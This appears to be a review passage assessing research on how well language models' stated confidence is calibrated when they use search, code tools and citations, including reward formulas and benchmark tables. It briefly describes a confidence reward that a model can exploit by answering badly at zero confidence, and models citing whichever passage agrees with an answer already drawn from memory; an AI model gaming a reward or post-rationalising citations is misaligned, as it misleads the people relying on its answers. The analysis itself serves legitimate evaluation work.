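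The rule could also preserve overconfidence. Under the rule, a model that would state 95 per cent confidence from memory should still state 95 per cent after reading two passages that disagree. In their discussion, the researchers describe a more modest aim of avoiding high confidence when the evidence is unreliable, even if the answer stays wrong. That aim is sensible, but a model could achieve it without going back to memory.

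The test favours answers from memory, because most of the questions are about settled facts that the models may well have seen in training, and the conflicting passages were invented. Questions about facts that changed after training would be a harder test.

The rule is a particular problem for a system that cites its sources. If the model answers from memory and then cites whichever passage agrees, the citation is post-rationalised by design. The system could instead treat memory as one more source, tell the reader that the passages disagree, and cite both.

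### Search tools and code tools

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared the effects of two kinds of tool on the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The model answered factual questions with and without search, and mathematics questions with and without a tool for running code. In one version the researchers only prompted the model to use the tool, and in another they also trained it to do so with reinforcement learning.

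| Questions | Tool | Measure | No tool | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | Accuracy | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% |
| | | Confidence when wrong | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | Accuracy | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% |
| | | Confidence when wrong | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| MATH-500 | Code | Accuracy | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% |
| | | Confidence when wrong | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

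Using search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while using code made it less confident in them. Results on two sets of competition mathematics problems showed the same pattern as those on MATH-500.

"Confidence when wrong" covers only the questions the model missed in all three versions. The comparison is fair because each figure refers to the same questions, but it leaves out every question that search helped the model answer. It therefore doesn't measure whether calibration got worse overall.

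On Natural Questions, calibration may have improved with search. If the model without search was about as sure of its other answers as of these, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 72 points (87.9 minus 15.5). The paper reports an ECE of 0.528 for the trained search agent, or a gap of about 53 points. For HotpotQA, the same calculation gives a gap of 67 points without search and 70 with it.

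Search may not be the only cause of the model's increased confidence in wrong answers. On Natural Questions, prompting the model to search raised that confidence by 0.022, and training raised it by another 0.047. The training rewarded correct answers but did not discourage confidence in wrong ones.

Xuan and colleagues suggest that running code and searching give the model different feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search usually returns pages whether or not they contain the answer. The model may then treat having searched as a reason to be confident.

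Models can still be overconfident when they can run code. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had models estimate whether an agent had completed difficult programming tasks. After seeing the finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex put the chance of success at 73 per cent on average, while the true rate was 35 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61 per cent, while the true rate was 27 per cent. The models could read the files but could not see the test results, which might have lowered their estimates.

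### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can include confidence in the training reward. An obvious way is to give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtract the squared error of the stated confidence. But at zero confidence, a right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong one, so a model can avoid any penalty by answering badly and stating zero confidence. With this reward, the 3-billion-parameter model's ECE on Natural Questions fell to 0.091, but its accuracy fell from 43.1 to 22.3 per cent.

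Xuan and colleagues therefore keep the rewards for right and wrong answers apart. If q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, the reward is

right answer: 1 + b₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)

wrong answer: −b₂ × q²

Here b₁ and b₂ are positive weights. A right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so giving up never pays. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when

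q = b₁p / (b₁p + b₂(1 − p))

With equal weights this is p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. If b₂ is twice b₁, a model that is right 80 per cent of the time does best by stating 67 per cent. The weights therefore affect whether the reward produces calibrated confidence or excessive caution.

On Natural Questions, the new reward lowered ECE without a noticeable loss of accuracy:

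| Model | ECE, ordinary search training | ECE, new reward | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.528 | 0.303 | 43.1% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.363 | 0.238 | 61.1% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.452 | 0.272 | 45.7% | 45.5% |

AUROC also rose for all three models, so the training did more than lower every figure by the same amount.

In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also let the model decline to answer. Their reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, minus half the squared error of the confidence. They sample several responses to the same question, use them to estimate the probability that the model's accuracy on it is below 50 per cent, and reward "I don't know" more when that probability is higher.

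One study tested two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three datasets, using five fixed Wikipedia passages per question. Mean expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 30.8 per cent, from 0.35 to 0.24. The study measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer, so the result may not apply to confidence that a model states.

The ECE also covers only the questions that the model answered. The published scores imply that Llama3-8B answered about 64 per cent of Natural Questions with a prompt alone and 39 per cent after training. Some of the reduction in ECE may therefore come from skipping hard questions, on which the model would have been most overconfident. The trained model is still much better for users, because wrong answers fell from about 37 to 12 per cent of all questions, while right answers fell only from about 27 to 26 per cent.

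### Judging how confident experts are

The most favourable result for search comes from *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025), which used a different task. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scientists label many statements as having low, medium, high or very high confidence, based on the evidence and how much experts agree. The researchers took sentences from these reports, hid the labels and asked models to supply them.

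On 300 sentences, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right label 48.7 per cent of the time without search and 89.3 per cent with it. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, and three non-experts in climate science had scored 36.2 per cent. More reasoning did not make up for the lack of search. Gemini 2.5 Flash peaked at 45.0 per cent with a short period of reasoning and dropped to 35.7 per cent when it reasoned for longer.

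The researchers conclude that the models mainly lacked access to the right evidence. A simpler explanation is that the search returned the answers themselves. The test sentences come from public reports that print the confidence label in brackets at the end of each one, so searching for a sentence could return it with its label. The researchers had also published the labelled dataset online.

The paper doesn't mention blocking the reports or the dataset from the search, and it discusses possible contamination only from training data. The models may not have copied the labels, but the results don't show whether they weighed the evidence or looked up the answer. A fairer test would exclude both sources from the search, or use statements that experts had labelled but not yet published.

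Even without a leak, the task doesn't measure the same thing as the other experiments, because a model can correctly report that scientists have low confidence in a statement and still be overconfident about its own answers. The system should find the printed label when a user wants to know the IPCC's view, but most claims an assistant makes have no such label.

### Partial evidence

A question may require several facts, and the search may find only some of them. Suppose someone asks where the founder of Aldermoor's water company went to school. A model that has found only the company's name still needs the founder's name and school, and it might fill in both from memory.

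Lathkar (2026) argues in *Anchored Confabulation* that giving a model one confirmed fact can make it more confidently wrong than giving it none. Lathkar took 160 MuSiQue questions that each need three linked facts and added the correct intermediate facts to the prompt one at a time. The paper's measure was 0.613 with no added facts, 0.656 with one, 0.595 with two and 0.536 with three.

These figures are AUROCs, not rates of confident errors. They measure how well confident wording predicts that another retrieval system, which links facts in a graph, would have given a better answer. Wording counts as confident if it has few hedging phrases and many names. A value above 0.5 means the model tended to sound surer on questions where the other system did better.

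The evidence that adding one fact has a special effect is weak. With 160 questions, each value has a standard error of roughly 0.04, about the same as the rise from 0.613 to 0.656. The reported significance tests compare each value with 0.5, not with the previous value. The researcher also set the labels before adding any facts, so they don't show whether the new answers were wrong.

The effect did not appear on shorter or longer questions:

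| Facts needed | No added facts | One added fact |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.682 | 0.676 |
| Three | 0.613 | 0.656 |
| Four | 0.672 | 0.649 |

The abstract describes a weaker spike for questions that need four facts, but the published figures show a fall. Llama-3.1-8B showed no rise on three-fact questions either.

Lathkar also reports that a prompt asking for humility lowered the measure by 0.118, but that is the difference between GPT-4o's score with the prompt (0.538) and Claude Sonnet's score without it (0.656). GPT-4o apparently scored 0.564 without the prompt, which would make the reduction only 0.026. This experiment provides little support for the worry about partial evidence, though the worry is reasonable.

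### Source quality, task and model size

Much of the disagreement between these studies probably comes from differences in how often the sources contain the answer. Xuan and colleagues tested their 3-billion-parameter search agent on SimpleQA-verified, a set of short factual questions. It got about 35 per cent right when searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and 76 per cent when searching the live web. At those accuracies, a model that was always certain would be overconfident by about 65 percentage points with Wikipedia and 24 with the live web. Better sources can therefore improve calibration even if the model is no better at judging them.

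The task matters too. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten leading models on forecasting. The models gave probabilities for 150 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market, at five points in each market's life. The search tool returned only pages from before the forecast date, when the events had not yet happened, so the models should not have been able to find the answers.

The researchers compared the models' Brier scores with those of the market:

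skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

Search raised this score for all ten models when the five dates were combined, by 0.14 to 0.59, but lowered it in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date. It raised every model's score on economics and sport, but lowered the scores of seven of the ten on politics. GPT-5.2 scored −0.005 on politics without search, nearly matching the market, and −0.484 with it. The paper gives no margins of error for these comparisons, and each category has only 30 markets, so the political result may be partly due to chance.

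These results suggest that evidence can improve stated probabilities without revealing the answer. However, the Brier score combines calibration with the ability to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, so search could have improved either.

Model size is another likely reason, though no study here isolates its effect. NOVA, CalibraRL and the search experiments by Xuan and colleagues all used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Leading models are still overconfident, though less severely. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 per cent confidence but was right about 82 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when the researchers buried it.

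Grading errors can also make a model seem overconfident. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), correcting exact-match grading errors raised measured accuracy by four points for DeepSeek and three for Claude Sonnet. Errors of that size would matter for a well-calibrated model but can't explain an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.4.

### Confidence in individual citations

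None of these experiments tests a model's stated confidence in an individual citation. Most use one confidence figure for a whole answer. If the answer contains three claims and five citations, the reader can't tell from a figure of 80 per cent which source to check.

Some studies attach confidence to single claims. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence* checked 100 claims from biographies. Average confidence was 0.919 for the 83 claims that checkers found to be supported and 0.830 for the five they found to be contradicted. Supported claims should receive higher confidence, as they did here, but five contradicted claims are too few to measure calibration, and one of them had a confidence of at least 0.90.

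Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, describe a research agent that updates its confidence as it searches and reads. They want readers to see how reliable each claim in a report is, but they measured calibration only on answers to separate questions. The agent's normalised expected calibration error on those answers was 0.34, compared with 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet. For the reports themselves, they provide case studies.

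One of these shows how such a score can mislead. The agent searched for the investment principles of the Chinese businessman Duan Yongping, and one result listed three of them. At that point the agent's confidence was 3. It then opened the result, and its confidence rose to 8, even though the page contained only the sentence it had already seen.

Another approach has a model score each claim against a reference text and return the parts that support its decision. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) uses a prompt of this kind, so a reader could check each score against the returned excerpt. However, the prompt tells the model to give a score of 0 if the claim is false, contradicts the text or lacks good support, so a low score could mean that the claim is wrong or only that the text doesn't cover it.

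The closest experiment is in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, which scores every pair of claim and cited passage using a separate checker rather than the model that wrote the answer. On one set of human-labelled scientific claims, the score averaged 0.54 for supported claims and 0.20 for the rest. The score separates the two groups fairly well, but a reader who took 0.54 as a probability would doubt many sound citations.

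The measured share of unsupported citations also depends heavily on the checker, ranging from about 3 to 18 per cent when five checkers were applied to the same answers. The checkers mostly agreed about which citations were supported but often disagreed about which to flag. A confidence figure calibrated against one checker could therefore look badly calibrated against another.

To test confidence in individual citations, researchers could ask the model for separate estimates of how likely it is that the cited passage supports the claim, that the claim is true, and that the model used the passage in producing its answer. They could then check each estimate against labels for that question. However, a model may have no reliable way to report whether it used a passage.
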